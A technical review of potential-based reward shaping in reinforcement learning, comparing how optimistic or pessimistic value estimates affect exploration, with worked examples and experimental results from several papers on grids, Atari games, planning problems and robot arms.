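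When costs are treated as negative rewards, V* is minus the true remaining cost, so a heuristic that underestimates costs gives a potential that overestimates values. In reinforcement learning, an "admissible" potential is therefore an optimistic one, meaning Φ ≥ V*.

With discounting, a potential is consistent if *every* action satisfies E[r + γΦ(s′)] ≤ Φ(s), whereas improvability requires the reverse inequality for *at least one* action. V* has both properties, and all other consistent potentials lie on or above it.

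A* can miss the shortest route if its heuristic is not admissible. Suppose one route to the goal goes through A and has length 1 + 1 = 2, while another goes through B and has length 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. The heuristic is 1 at B, which is admissible, but 5 at A, where the remaining distance is only 1. A* compares 1 + 5 = 6 for A with 2 + 1 = 3 for B and takes B. It then reaches the goal with a route of length 3.5, which is below 6, so it stops without looking beyond A. A heuristic of 0 at A would also be wrong, but A* would then take A first and find the shorter route.

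### Why exploration needs optimism

A learning agent has the same problem, but without the map. The R-max algorithm builds a model of the task from experience. It treats an action in a given state as known once the agent has tried it there a fixed number of times. When it plans with the model, it assumes that every unknown action has the highest value possible in the task. The agent therefore either does well or goes somewhere it will learn something.

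This assumption makes all unknown actions look equally good. Rao and Whiteson argue in *V-MAX* that R-max performs poorly in practice because this makes the agent's early exploration in each state effectively random.

*Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) brought potentials into algorithms that learn a model. If the model is complete, shaping rewards don't affect a planner that looks all the way ahead, because the potentials cancel. In R-max, they matter when a plan reaches an unknown action. If the agent assumes that an unknown action in state s has a shaped value of 0, it in effect assumes an original value of Φ(s).

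Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent has found a route worth 0.8. An unexplored room lies three steps away. If the room's potential is 1, going there is worth at most 0.729, so the agent ignores it. If the potential is 2, going there looks worth 1.458, so the agent explores it. A lower potential saves the agent the trip, which is safe as long as the potential doesn't fall below the room's true value.

An underestimate can do permanent damage. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors, each of which ends the episode. The left door gives a reward of 0.5 and the right door gives 0.9, so V* is 0.9. The agent happens to try the left door first.

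- With a potential of 0.4, the left door now looks better than an unknown one. The agent uses it for ever and loses 0.4 per episode.
- With a potential of 0.6, the unknown door looks better, so the agent tries it and finds the 0.9.
- With a potential of 5, the agent also tries both doors and then settles on the right one.

An overestimate attracts the agent to the place where it will discover the error, while an underestimate keeps it away. The middle case shows that admissibility is stricter than necessary. A potential of 0.6 is too low, but it still exceeds the value of the worse door. (Occasional random actions would eventually take the agent through the right door, but in a long task this can take exponentially many episodes, as in the earlier tree.)

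Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) quantify the benefit in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*. They give the agent a heuristic U(s, a) that is never below Q*(s, a), and count the steps at which its policy is more than ε worse than optimal. With high probability, that count stays below the bounds in the table, which omit constants and logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and U_max is an upper limit on U. Delayed Q-learning is Q-learning that collects several samples before changing an estimate.

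| Algorithm | Bound without prior knowledge | Bound with the heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| R-max | S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | U_max³ × S × N / (ε³(1 − γ)³) |
| Delayed Q-learning | SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | U_max³ × D / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁴) |

N is the number of state-action pairs for which U(s, a) is at least V*(s) − ε. D is the sum of all positive values of U(s, a) − V*(s). R-max therefore benefits only when the heuristic rules out an action, whereas Delayed Q-learning benefits from any reduction in the overestimate.

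An admissible potential gives every action in a state the same value, Φ(s) ≥ V*(s), so it never rules out an action by itself and N stays at SA. It can still improve R-max's bound by lowering U_max. With γ = 0.99, a drop in U_max from 100 to 10 makes the bound a thousand times smaller. For Delayed Q-learning, the exact V* reduces D to zero. The formula must leave out a smaller term, because it implies that this agent makes no mistakes, yet an agent that knows only V* must still find out what its actions do.

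Admissible potentials are often easy to find. Grzes and Kudenko have R-max learn its potential during training, using the "free space assumption" that untested moves are not blocked. Obstacles can only make routes longer, so any error this assumption causes is an overestimate of a state's value. The straight-line distance that ignored a wall is admissible for the same reason. It barely shortened the planner's lookahead horizon, but it would never stop an R-max agent from finding the way around the wall.

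### Smaller bonuses and capped values

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyses a more refined kind of optimism. It starts from UCBVI, an algorithm for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. After each episode, UCBVI estimates the transition probabilities from the transitions it has counted, then plans to the end of an episode with a bonus added to each reward. The bonus is roughly H/√n for an action the agent has tried n times, large enough to keep the estimated values at or above the true ones with high probability.

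Their version, UCBVI-Shaped, also receives an estimate Ṽ of V* and a factor β ≥ 1. They introduce the method with a two-sided condition:

Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

For example, if V* is 12 and β is 1.5, Ṽ can be anything from 8 to 12. The formal assumption needs only the right-hand half, V* ≤ βṼ. The estimate Ṽ may therefore be too low, but βṼ must be optimistic because the algorithm uses it wherever it needs an upper limit. The left-hand half, Ṽ ≤ V*, keeps βṼ from being more than β times too high.

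With the estimate Ṽ, the bonus becomes roughly βṼ/√n, where Ṽ is averaged over the states the action leads to. If H is 100 and βṼ is about 10 in those states, the bonus is a tenth as large, and it falls to any given level after a hundredth as many tries. The algorithm also caps the estimated value of every state s at βṼ(s).

Neither change adds anything to the reward beyond the bonus UCBVI already had. An ordinary potential would not help here, because UCBVI plans to the end of the episode and the potentials would cancel.

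The cap lets the agent abandon whole regions. Once the agent knows where an action leads, its estimate of the action's value can't be much higher than r + βṼ(next state). If this bound is below V*(s), the agent soon stops taking the action. It also stops visiting any state it can reach only through such actions.

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor with 20 steps remaining. The goal is five steps to the right and gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there, so V* is 15. After one step to the left, the agent has 19 steps remaining and is six steps from the goal, so V* is 13.

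- If βṼ is 10% above V* everywhere, the cap on the left-hand state is 14.3. This is below 15, so the agent can soon rule out the entire left side.
- If βṼ is 50% above V*, the cap is 19.5 and the agent keeps exploring to the left. Five steps in, V* is 5 and the next state is worth 3, with a cap of 4.5. Only there can the agent rule out going further.

The regret is the total amount by which the agent's expected returns fall short of the optimum. Without constants and logarithms, the leading terms of the bounds after T episodes are

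UCBVI: H² × √(SAT)

UCBVI-Shaped: H × βṼ_max × √(S_left × A × T)

where Ṽ_max is the largest estimate in any state and S_left is the number of states that the cap doesn't rule out. If βṼ_max is half of H and the cap rules out half of the states, the leading term falls to about 35% of its former size. The price of ruling states out is a further term that grows only logarithmically with T, but becomes large if the cap rules actions out by a narrow margin. And because the bound uses the *largest* estimate, smaller bonuses improve it only if even the best state is worth much less than H.

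Gupta and colleagues tested the method in three deterministic mazes: an open grid, a single corridor with the goal at the far end, and a double corridor where the agent starts in the middle. They made the estimates by multiplying V* in each state by an independent random factor whose range depended on β. At β = 1.5 and 1.9, the full method had the lowest regret. The version with only the cap usually came next, followed by the version with only the smaller bonus and then plain UCBVI.

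The gain was large in the double corridor, where the cap could rule out one side, and much smaller in the single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 gave similar results, but very large values slowed learning. Learning was less sensitive to β in the open grid than in the corridors, which have few routes to the goal.

A designer usually doesn't know β, so Gupta and colleagues also ran several values of β in parallel and gradually favoured those with higher returns. This worked about as well as knowing β, except when β was large.

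These experiments support the theory, but they use estimates that are unusually easy to exploit. Their errors are random and independent around V*, whereas a designer's potential tends to be wrong in the same way over a whole region, as when it ignores a wall. The experiments also do not test ordinary potential-based shaping, so they show the benefit of an upper limit on V* rather than of extra rewards.

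### Predictions for individual actions

*Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) studies an agent that receives predictions of Q* for every state and action, rather than a potential. The predictions might come from a simulator or an earlier, similar task.

The direction of a potential's error matters more than its accuracy. Suppose there is one state and ten actions. The best action gives an average reward of 1, and the other nine each give an average of 0.95.

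- If the prediction is 0.95 for all ten actions, it is wrong about only one of them. But that one is the best action, so the agent has no hint of which it is. The regret is on the order of 10/0.05 = 200, no better than without predictions.
- If the prediction is right for every action except one of the bad ones, the regret is on the order of 1/0.05 = 20.

Their condition, called distillation, requires the prediction for the best action in every state to be at least its true value. Predictions for bad actions can be arbitrarily low, which is an advantage over the heuristics that Strehl and colleagues require. The agent loses time when a prediction makes a bad action look at least as good as the best one, or puts the best action above its true value. The regret bound then depends on the number of these misleading state-action pairs instead of on all SA pairs for each step of the episode.

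The algorithm for the one-state case shows why overestimates and underestimates have different effects. For each action, the agent keeps a range that very likely contains the true value. It moves any prediction outside its range to the nearest end, then takes the action with the highest adjusted prediction. If a prediction is too high, the agent keeps taking that action, which lowers the top of the range and removes the error. If the best action's prediction is too low, the agent may never take that action, so the range never narrows and the error remains.

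To guard against this, the agent ignores the predictions for an initial share λ of its steps. With λ = 0.01, this initial exploration adds regret of about a tenth of the usual bound even when the predictions are good, and the guarantee is about ten times worse than the usual bound when they are bad.

Golowich and Moitra also allow the best action's prediction to be too low by a small amount ε, but in the full problem this adds 4ε(H + 1)H to the bound on regret per step. Regret per step can't exceed 1 anyway, so for episodes of H = 20 steps the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.0006.

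This result gives no guarantee if we turn a potential into predictions by assigning every action in a state the value Φ(s). Even with the exact V*, every bad action then looks as good as the best one and so counts as misleading. UCBVI-Shaped avoids this problem because it learns where actions lead and compares the value estimates of those states. Gupta and colleagues add that predictions of Q* can at most reduce the number of actions worth trying, while their method can remove entire regions from the search.

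### Upper bounds from misleading recordings

Recordings of other agents are a natural source for a potential, but they can mislead if those agents saw something the learner can't. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* gives the example of a robot crossing a hallway with small or big steps. When the robot is unstable, the step it needs to regain its balance varies at random. A competent demonstrator can sense which step to take, but the learner can't.

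For the learner, V* is 5.0 when the robot is unstable and 5.5 when it is stable. A standard estimate from the competent demonstrator's recordings gives 10 in both cases, because that demonstrator always recovers. With this potential, the robot gets no reward for becoming stable. Recordings of an incompetent demonstrator are worse, since they make stability look harmful.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* replaces these estimates with an upper bound that holds whatever the demonstrator could see. Suppose that in some state the demonstrator chose a certain action 80% of the time. The recorded reward then averaged 0.3, and the next states had an average bound of 2. In the other 20% of cases, the recordings don't show what the action would have done, so the method assumes the best possible outcome. If the highest reward is 1 and the highest bound on any next state is 4,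 the action's bound is

0.8 × (0.3 + 2) + 0.2 × (1 + 4) = 2.84

A state's bound is the highest bound among its actions. With several sets of recordings, the method takes the lowest of their bounds, since all of them are valid.

For the robot, this gives 9.0 when it is unstable and 9.5 when it is stable. Both are far too high, but the difference of 0.5 is exactly right. The naive estimate of 10 was also above V* in both states, so overestimating isn't enough to make a potential useful; the differences between states must also have the right sign.

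The learner is a version of Q-learning that starts with estimates of zero and adds bonuses for rarely tried actions. Here the potential is used as a shaping reward, and it also sets the size of the bonus and a cap on the estimates. The correct shaped values are V* − Φ. If Φ ≥ V*, these are never positive, so estimates that start at zero are optimistic. By Wiewiora's theorem, starting at zero with the shaping reward is equivalent to starting ordinary Q-learning at Φ without it.

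The resulting regret bound grows with H⁵ for some state-action pairs and H⁶ for the rest, while the unshaped algorithm's bound grows with H⁶ for all pairs. How many pairs benefit depends on how tight the potential is. If the potential is too high by the same amount c everywhere, a pair meets the paper's condition roughly when the action leads to states whose V* is at least c lower. The robot's potential is 4 too high and the two states' V* values differ by 0.5, so moving between them doesn't qualify.

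The experiments use small grids, some with lava, where wind can push the agent off course. The demonstrators could sense the wind, but the learner could not. In a grid without lava, all the shaped agents did about equally well. In the lava grids, one demonstrator had taken a short route along the lava whenever the air was still. Potentials estimated naively from the recordings drew the learner onto that route, where the wind blew it into the lava. The learner learned faster when the upper bound was used as the potential instead.

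The informative comparison is with the naive potentials. The unshaped algorithm also did badly, but the paper gives another reason to expect this. The algorithm assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which these grids don't have, and starts from estimates of H.

### When it is safer to err low

All these agents can correct an overestimate by visiting the state and learning its true value. A short-horizon agent can't, because it permanently substitutes the potential for the rewards beyond its horizon. A state whose potential is too high therefore stays attractive however often the agent visits it, which is why the corridor planner whose potential was twice V* lingered outside the goal.

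If the potential is improvable and such an agent always takes the action with the highest E[r + γΦ(s′)], its actual return is on average at least the potential of its starting state.

But being below V* is not enough for this. In the corridor, a potential that equals V* everywhere except at distance 2, where it is 0, never exceeds V* but isn't improvable. At distance 3, a step toward the goal scores 0 and a step away scores 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656, so a one-step planner steps away. At distance 4 it steps back to distance 3, and it repeats these two moves forever. Halving V* everywhere did not cause this problem, because the potential stayed improvable.

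The table compares the methods by what each one assumes, which errors it can tolerate and what it gains.

| Method | Assumption | Errors it tolerates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | Φ ≥ V* | Too high | Finds the cheapest route with less search |
| R-max with a heuristic | U ≥ Q* | Too high | Fewer steps with a poor policy |
| UCBVI-Shaped | βṼ ≥ V* | Too high, or too low by a factor of up to β | Smaller bonuses and fewer states to explore |
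| Predictions of Q* | The best action's prediction is not too low | Too high for a few actions, too low for any bad action | Regret depends on the number of misleading predictions |
| Bounds from confounded recordings | V* ≤ Φ ≤ H | Too high | One factor of H less for some actions |
| HuRL | Φ is improvable | Too low | A shorter horizon with limited bias |

A designer whose estimate Ṽ satisfies Gupta and colleagues' two-sided condition could in principle use βṼ to guide exploration and Ṽ to stand in for later rewards. The second use would still require checking that Ṽ is improvable, because independent random errors like those in their experiments could easily create a dip like the one at distance 2.

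## Which practical potentials have sped learning up, and which have slowed it down?

Designers have derived potentials from distances, simplified versions of the task, planning programs, the agent's own experience and AI models that compare images. All of these potentials are attempts to estimate V*, and each type is inaccurate in a different way.

### Distances and subgoals

Klassen shows that Ng and colleagues compared learning without shaping to learning with two potentials on the open grid described earlier, where every step gives a reward of −1. The first potential was their full estimate of V*, −d/0.8, where d is the distance to the goal, and the second was half of that.

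The table gives the average shaped reward for attempting to move toward or away from the goal when the agent isn't at an edge. A potential also acts as a set of starting values, by Wiewiora's theorem, so the last column gives the starting value for a state 18 steps from the goal, the longest distance in a 10-by-10 grid.

| Potential | Move toward the goal | Move away | Effective starting value at distance 18 |
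|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Half scale | −0.5 | −1.5 | −11.25 |
| Full scale | 0 | −2 | −22.5 |

V* in that state is about −22.5, so the full potential is almost ideal. With the half-scale potential, a move toward the goal still yields 1 more reward than a move away. The starting values are too high, but only by half as much as without shaping, and this overestimate encourages exploration.

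Ng and colleagues reported large savings in learning time on an open grid, but this is a very favourable test because distance determines V* almost exactly. Straight-line distance barely helped the planner in the dead-end example, where it ignored a wall.

The flag task used a cruder estimate, which depends only on how many of the four flags the agent has. If the whole task takes about t steps, each flag raises the potential by t/5 and all other steps leave it unchanged. With t = 40, picking up a flag gives a shaped reward of 7, while every other step gives −1 whichever way the agent goes. The potential therefore can't help the agent find a flag, but it does reward the agent as soon as it finds one, even if it has never finished the task. Ng and colleagues also tried a second, more finely tuned potential.

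### Simplified versions of the task

When V* is too hard to guess, a designer can solve a simplified task and use its values as the potential. Canonaco and colleagues did this for their eight-room maze, giving every cell in a room the same potential.

The discount factor was 0.9 for a move between rooms and 0.98 for a single step, which is equivalent to a move between rooms taking about five steps. The agent gets useful feedback only when it changes rooms. Each step within a room lowers its reward by 0.02 times the room's potential.

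The experiments also covered three Atari games, with ten runs per setting and up to 50 million steps per run. The shaped agent was a simple neural network that read the 128 numbers in the console's memory. The baselines were the same network without shaping and a standard network that learned from screen images.

| Game | Simplified version | States | Result with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Cross an empty road once, with no cars | 177 | Faster than without shaping, but worse in the end than the image-based agent |
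| Q*Bert | Colour all the tiles, with no enemies | 1,172,830 | As good as the image-based agent after about a quarter of the experience |
| Venture | Visit every room from the main hall, with no monsters | 106,929 | Best of the three agents by a wide margin |

Canonaco and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. In Venture, the agent must carry out a long plan before it gets any reward, so it has the most to gain from earlier feedback. The empty road is a poor model of Freeway because most of the game is dodging cars.

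The Q*Bert figure overstates the effect of shaping because the agent in that comparison also received preprocessed input, in which every level used the same pair of colours. In separate tests, shaping and preprocessing each helped alone, and the combination did best.

The shaping rewards in Q*Bert also weren't strictly potential-based. The simplified game has a reward only at the end, so with its exact values as the potential, every optimal move gives a shaping reward of 0. Canonaco and colleagues raised this to 0.1, which lets an agent collect shaping reward by repeating a loop, something potentials are meant to prevent. For example, the agent can hop back and forth between two tiles it has already coloured, one of which is closer to the next uncoloured tile. It gains 0.1 hopping toward that tile and loses at most 0.02 hopping back, so each round trip adds at least 0.08. Colouring a new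 tile adds 0.05 on the same scale. The agents still scored well, but the guarantee of policy invariance doesn't cover them.

Leaving out details can also make a potential misleading. Venture's treasure rooms contain aggressive monsters, and the best way to the treasure depends on where they are. A potential based on a version of the game without monsters would reward the shortest path even when a monster stands on it. Canonaco and colleagues say that ignoring the monsters in these rooms hurts performance, so they shaped rewards only in the main hall. The potential ignored the hall's monsters too, but this didn't spoil the result. An omission seems to do serious harm only when it often changes which move is best.

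### Step counts from planning programs

In classical planning, a program is given the exact effects of every action and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as stacking blocks in a given order. Planning programs already contain general-purpose heuristics that estimate the number of steps left from an easier problem in which actions never undo anything. Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021) turned two of these heuristics, FF and additive, into potentials in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*.

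The obvious potential is minus the number of steps left, h. But even if h is exactly right, this isn't V* when the agent discounts. With a reward of −1 per step,

V* = −(1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ)

because later penalties count for less. The table shows the difference for γ = 0.99.

| Steps left | V* | Value left to learn if the potential is minus the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | −63.4 | 36.6 |
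| 1,000 | −100 | 900 |

For long problems, the agent would have to learn a correction much larger than V* itself. Gehring and colleagues therefore put the heuristic's estimate into the formula for V* and use the result as the potential. If the estimate is exact, the agent has no correction to learn. The formula also handles dead ends, where the goal is unreachable and the heuristic can return infinity. The potential there becomes −100, the correct value of receiving a reward of −1 at every step forever.

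The converted potential gives a weak signal far from the goal. A wrong step that takes the agent one step further away has a shaped reward of −0.73 at 100 steps from the goal, but between −0.0001 and 0 at 1,000 steps. The action gap in the original task is equally small, so the conversion doesn't cause the weak signal.

Gehring and colleagues trained agents on eight types of planning problem, with 20 runs per setting and 50,000 steps per run. The FF potential increased the number of goals the agent reached during training in all eight types, and the additive potential increased it in seven. The exception was a task of visiting every location, where the agent reached 198 goals with the additive potential and 211 without shaping.

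They then gave the learned values to a search program and counted how many new problems it solved within 100,000 evaluated states. The table shows four of the eight types, each with 250 test problems. Figures with shaping are all for the FF potential.

| Problem type | Goals in training, no shaping | Goals in training, with shaping | Solved with FF alone | Solved after training without shaping | Solved after training with shaping |
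|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 362 | 621 | 87 | 73 | 104 |
| Ferry | 516 | 949 | 250 | 40 | 250 |
| Logistics | 93 | 488 | 243 | 0 | 80 |
| Satellite | 212 | 654 | 222 | 27 | 163 |

Agents trained with shaping do much better than those trained without it, but the number of goals they reach reflects a head start as well as any faster learning. The agents know the transition model and choose actions by looking one step ahead, so a shaped agent can follow the heuristic from its first step. The search program likewise uses the heuristic plus the learned correction.

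Compared with the heuristic alone, which is the fairer baseline, training helped in the blocks problems but cut the number of solved problems from 243 to 80 in logistics and from 222 to 163 in satellite. One possible cause is that the test problems were larger than the training problems, since a correction that fits small problems can worsen a good estimate for large ones. In the blocks problems, for instance, the agents trained with 2 to 6 objects and were tested with 10 to 50. Results also varied a lot between runs. With the additive heuristic in logistics, the best run solved 115 problems and the average run 54, compared with 106 for the heuristic alone.

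### Potentials that the agent learns during training

An agent can also learn a rough potential while it learns the task. Grześ and Kudenko (2010) did this in Mountain Car in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*. They used SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but updates its estimates with the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

Position and speed are continuous in this task, so a table-based learner has to divide them into cells. Grześ and Kudenko's agent learned action values on a fine grid and state values on a coarse one at the same time, and used the coarse values as the potential for the fine grid. Information about a reward passes through fewer cells on the coarse grid, so it reaches earlier states sooner. The designer only needs to know how to divide the task into cells.

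The car received a reward of 1 for reaching the top of the right-hand hill and −1 for reaching the top of the left-hand one. The table gives the total reward collected by the time the unshaped agent had collected 1,500, averaged over ten runs.

| Cells in the fine grid | Fine cells per coarse cell | Episodes so far | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 | 4 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
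| 1,600 | 8 | 20,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 10,000 | 20 | About 47,000 | 1,500 | About 7,200 |

The advantage grew with the number of cells, as it should if the main obstacle is the time that news takes to travel. But the baseline was weak. Plain SARSA updates one cell at a time, and other methods also speed this up, for example by updating all recently visited cells at once. The experiment doesn't show whether the coarse potential would beat them. The printed algorithm also doesn't set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, so it doesn't meet the conditions for policy invariance. (Grześ published the rule about terminal states seven years later.)

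The bootstrapped shaping of Adamczyk and colleagues needs no second grid, because its potential is the agent's current estimate of V* multiplied by a constant η. This potential contains no information that the agent doesn't already have. We can see its effect in the earlier Q-learning example, where the agent walks straight to the goal in every episode with a learning rate of 1. We set η to 0.05, just below the limit for which they prove convergence.

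In the first episode, "toward" at distance 1 gets the value 1, as before. In the second, the step from distance 2 earns a shaping reward of 0.05 × 0.9, so its value becomes 0.945 instead of 0.9. Each further step back multiplies the value by another 1.05 relative to the unshaped value. The signal still reaches distance 5 in the fifth episode, but the value there is 0.797 instead of 0.656, about 22% higher. Bootstrapping therefore strengthens the early signal without making it arrive sooner, and it can't help an agent that has never found a reward.

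The upper limit on η falls as the horizon grows. With γ = 0.99, η has to stay below about 0.005, so the final potential is at most about half a percent of V*.

Another difficulty with all learned potentials is that the rewards change while the agent is learning from them. Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the speed of these changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

### Judgements from vision-language models

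A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses one to build a potential from a one-sentence description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer."

1. During training, the method picks random pairs of camera images from the agent's experience.
2. The model compares each pair and answers which image is closer to the goal.
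3. A smaller network learns to give every image a score, so that images the model prefers get higher scores.
4. The method squeezes the scores into the range from 0 to 0.9 and uses them as the potential. Reaching the goal pays 1, so even from the highest potential it remains worthwhile.

The model makes 20 comparisons for every 4,000 steps, or about 5,000 in a run of a million steps. In tests of different numbers, five comparisons per batch gave the worst results, while 10, 20 and 40 were about equally good.

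The experiments used soft actor-critic to train a simulated robot arm on seven tasks, with five runs per setting. They also measured how often the model's preferences were right. Always choosing the first image would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Tasks | Correct preferences | Compared with the task reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button, open a window | 59%, 55% | Much faster; all runs converged quickly |
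| Open a microwave, turn a knob, flip a switch | 75%, 70%, 60% | Faster, but slower and less reliable than in the first two tasks |
| Open a drawer, open a door | 48%, 49% | Slightly better |

A model that is right only 59% of the time can help this much because the scoring network combines thousands of its comparisons. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 100 such comparisons would be right about 97% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and this model was strongly biased towards whichever image came second. Because the order of the images was random, that bias favoured no particular image and partly averaged out.

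Label accuracy doesn't explain why learning was faster on some tasks than others, since labels were most accurate on the kitchen tasks, where learning was slower. Those tasks have more complicated controls and are harder to explore.

To isolate the effect of errors, the experimenters replaced the vision-language model in the door task with a program that knew the true distances and gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. They ran each setting 20 times. More accurate answers generally led to faster learning, and the benefit was clear at 60% accuracy and above. When most answers were wrong, the potential pointed away from the goal, and agents tended to learn more slowly at first than with the task reward alone.

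Yet even with every answer wrong, the shaped agents eventually did better than the unshaped ones. The paper suggests that they explored more efficiently, possibly because the potential is always positive. A step between two states with the same potential therefore gets a small negative shaping reward (−0.0045 if the potential is 0.45 and γ = 0.99). Like the step penalties discussed earlier, this encourages the agent to try new actions.

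The comparison also has a flaw that could explain the result. The algorithm learns from a store of past steps, which held the last 200,000 steps for the shaped agents but the last million for the unshaped ones, so the unshaped agents kept learning from their earliest failures throughout training. This flaw doesn't affect comparisons among shaped agents, so the evidence that accuracy matters is stronger than the evidence that completely wrong labels help.

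The experimenters also added the learned scores directly to the task reward, using a modified version of an earlier method. This worked about as well as using them as a potential in two of the five main tasks, but it interfered with learning in the other three because the agent could collect reward for states the model had wrongly scored as good. In the button task, the potential worked better than a hand-designed reward that used exact positions. That reward wasn't potential-based, so it may have done worse partly because it favoured a slightly different policy.

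### Who reports failures?

Most of these experiments come from papers that propose the potential they test, and researchers have little reason to publish a potential that didn't work. Results are less favourable where the researchers did not propose the shaping themselves, as in the robot experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, and in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*. The difference could also arise because researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

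A side experiment in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) includes both a success and a failure. The method, also called RECREG, trains an agent to collect rewards while obeying a safety rule. A 22-state automaton tracks how close the agent is to breaking the rule. A separate backup policy learns to avoid violations and takes over when the main policy chooses a risky action.

Goodall and Belardinelli tried to speed up learning of the backup policy with potentials that depend only on the automaton's state. The policy minimizes costs, so a high potential marks a bad state.

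- The first potential came from value iteration on the automaton, with a lower discount factor than the task's. It was higher in states closer to a violation.
- The second was the number of automaton steps needed to get back to the initial, safe state, and it was infinite once the agent had broken the rule.

In a 15-by-15 grid world, the first potential made learning slightly unstable and led to a worse final policy, while the second made learning more stable and led to the best policy. The difference was larger for a simpler learner that used Q-learning with a fixed penalty for violations. Its policy became completely cautious and collected no reward with the first potential, but became both safer and better at the task with the second.

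Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the simpler learner's collapse to scale. This learner has to balance reward against a penalty, and small changes in the cost can upset that balance. This would explain why the same potential harmed RECREG less, since RECREG learns the two goals separately.

A mismatch in discounting may also have contributed. RECREG's backup policy doesn't discount costs before a violation, but the shaping cost is γ × (new potential) − (old potential). If γ is the task's ordinary discount factor, the potentials don't cancel completely, and each step in a high-potential state reduces the total cost by (1 − γ) times the potential. The backup policy would then gain slightly from staying close to a violation.

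The second potential has the same mismatch, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation. But that potential also made the penalty for breaking the rule infinite, which changes the task itself. The harsher penalty may have helped as much as the information about the way back to safety. Running both potentials with matching discount factors and the same finite penalty would separate these effects.
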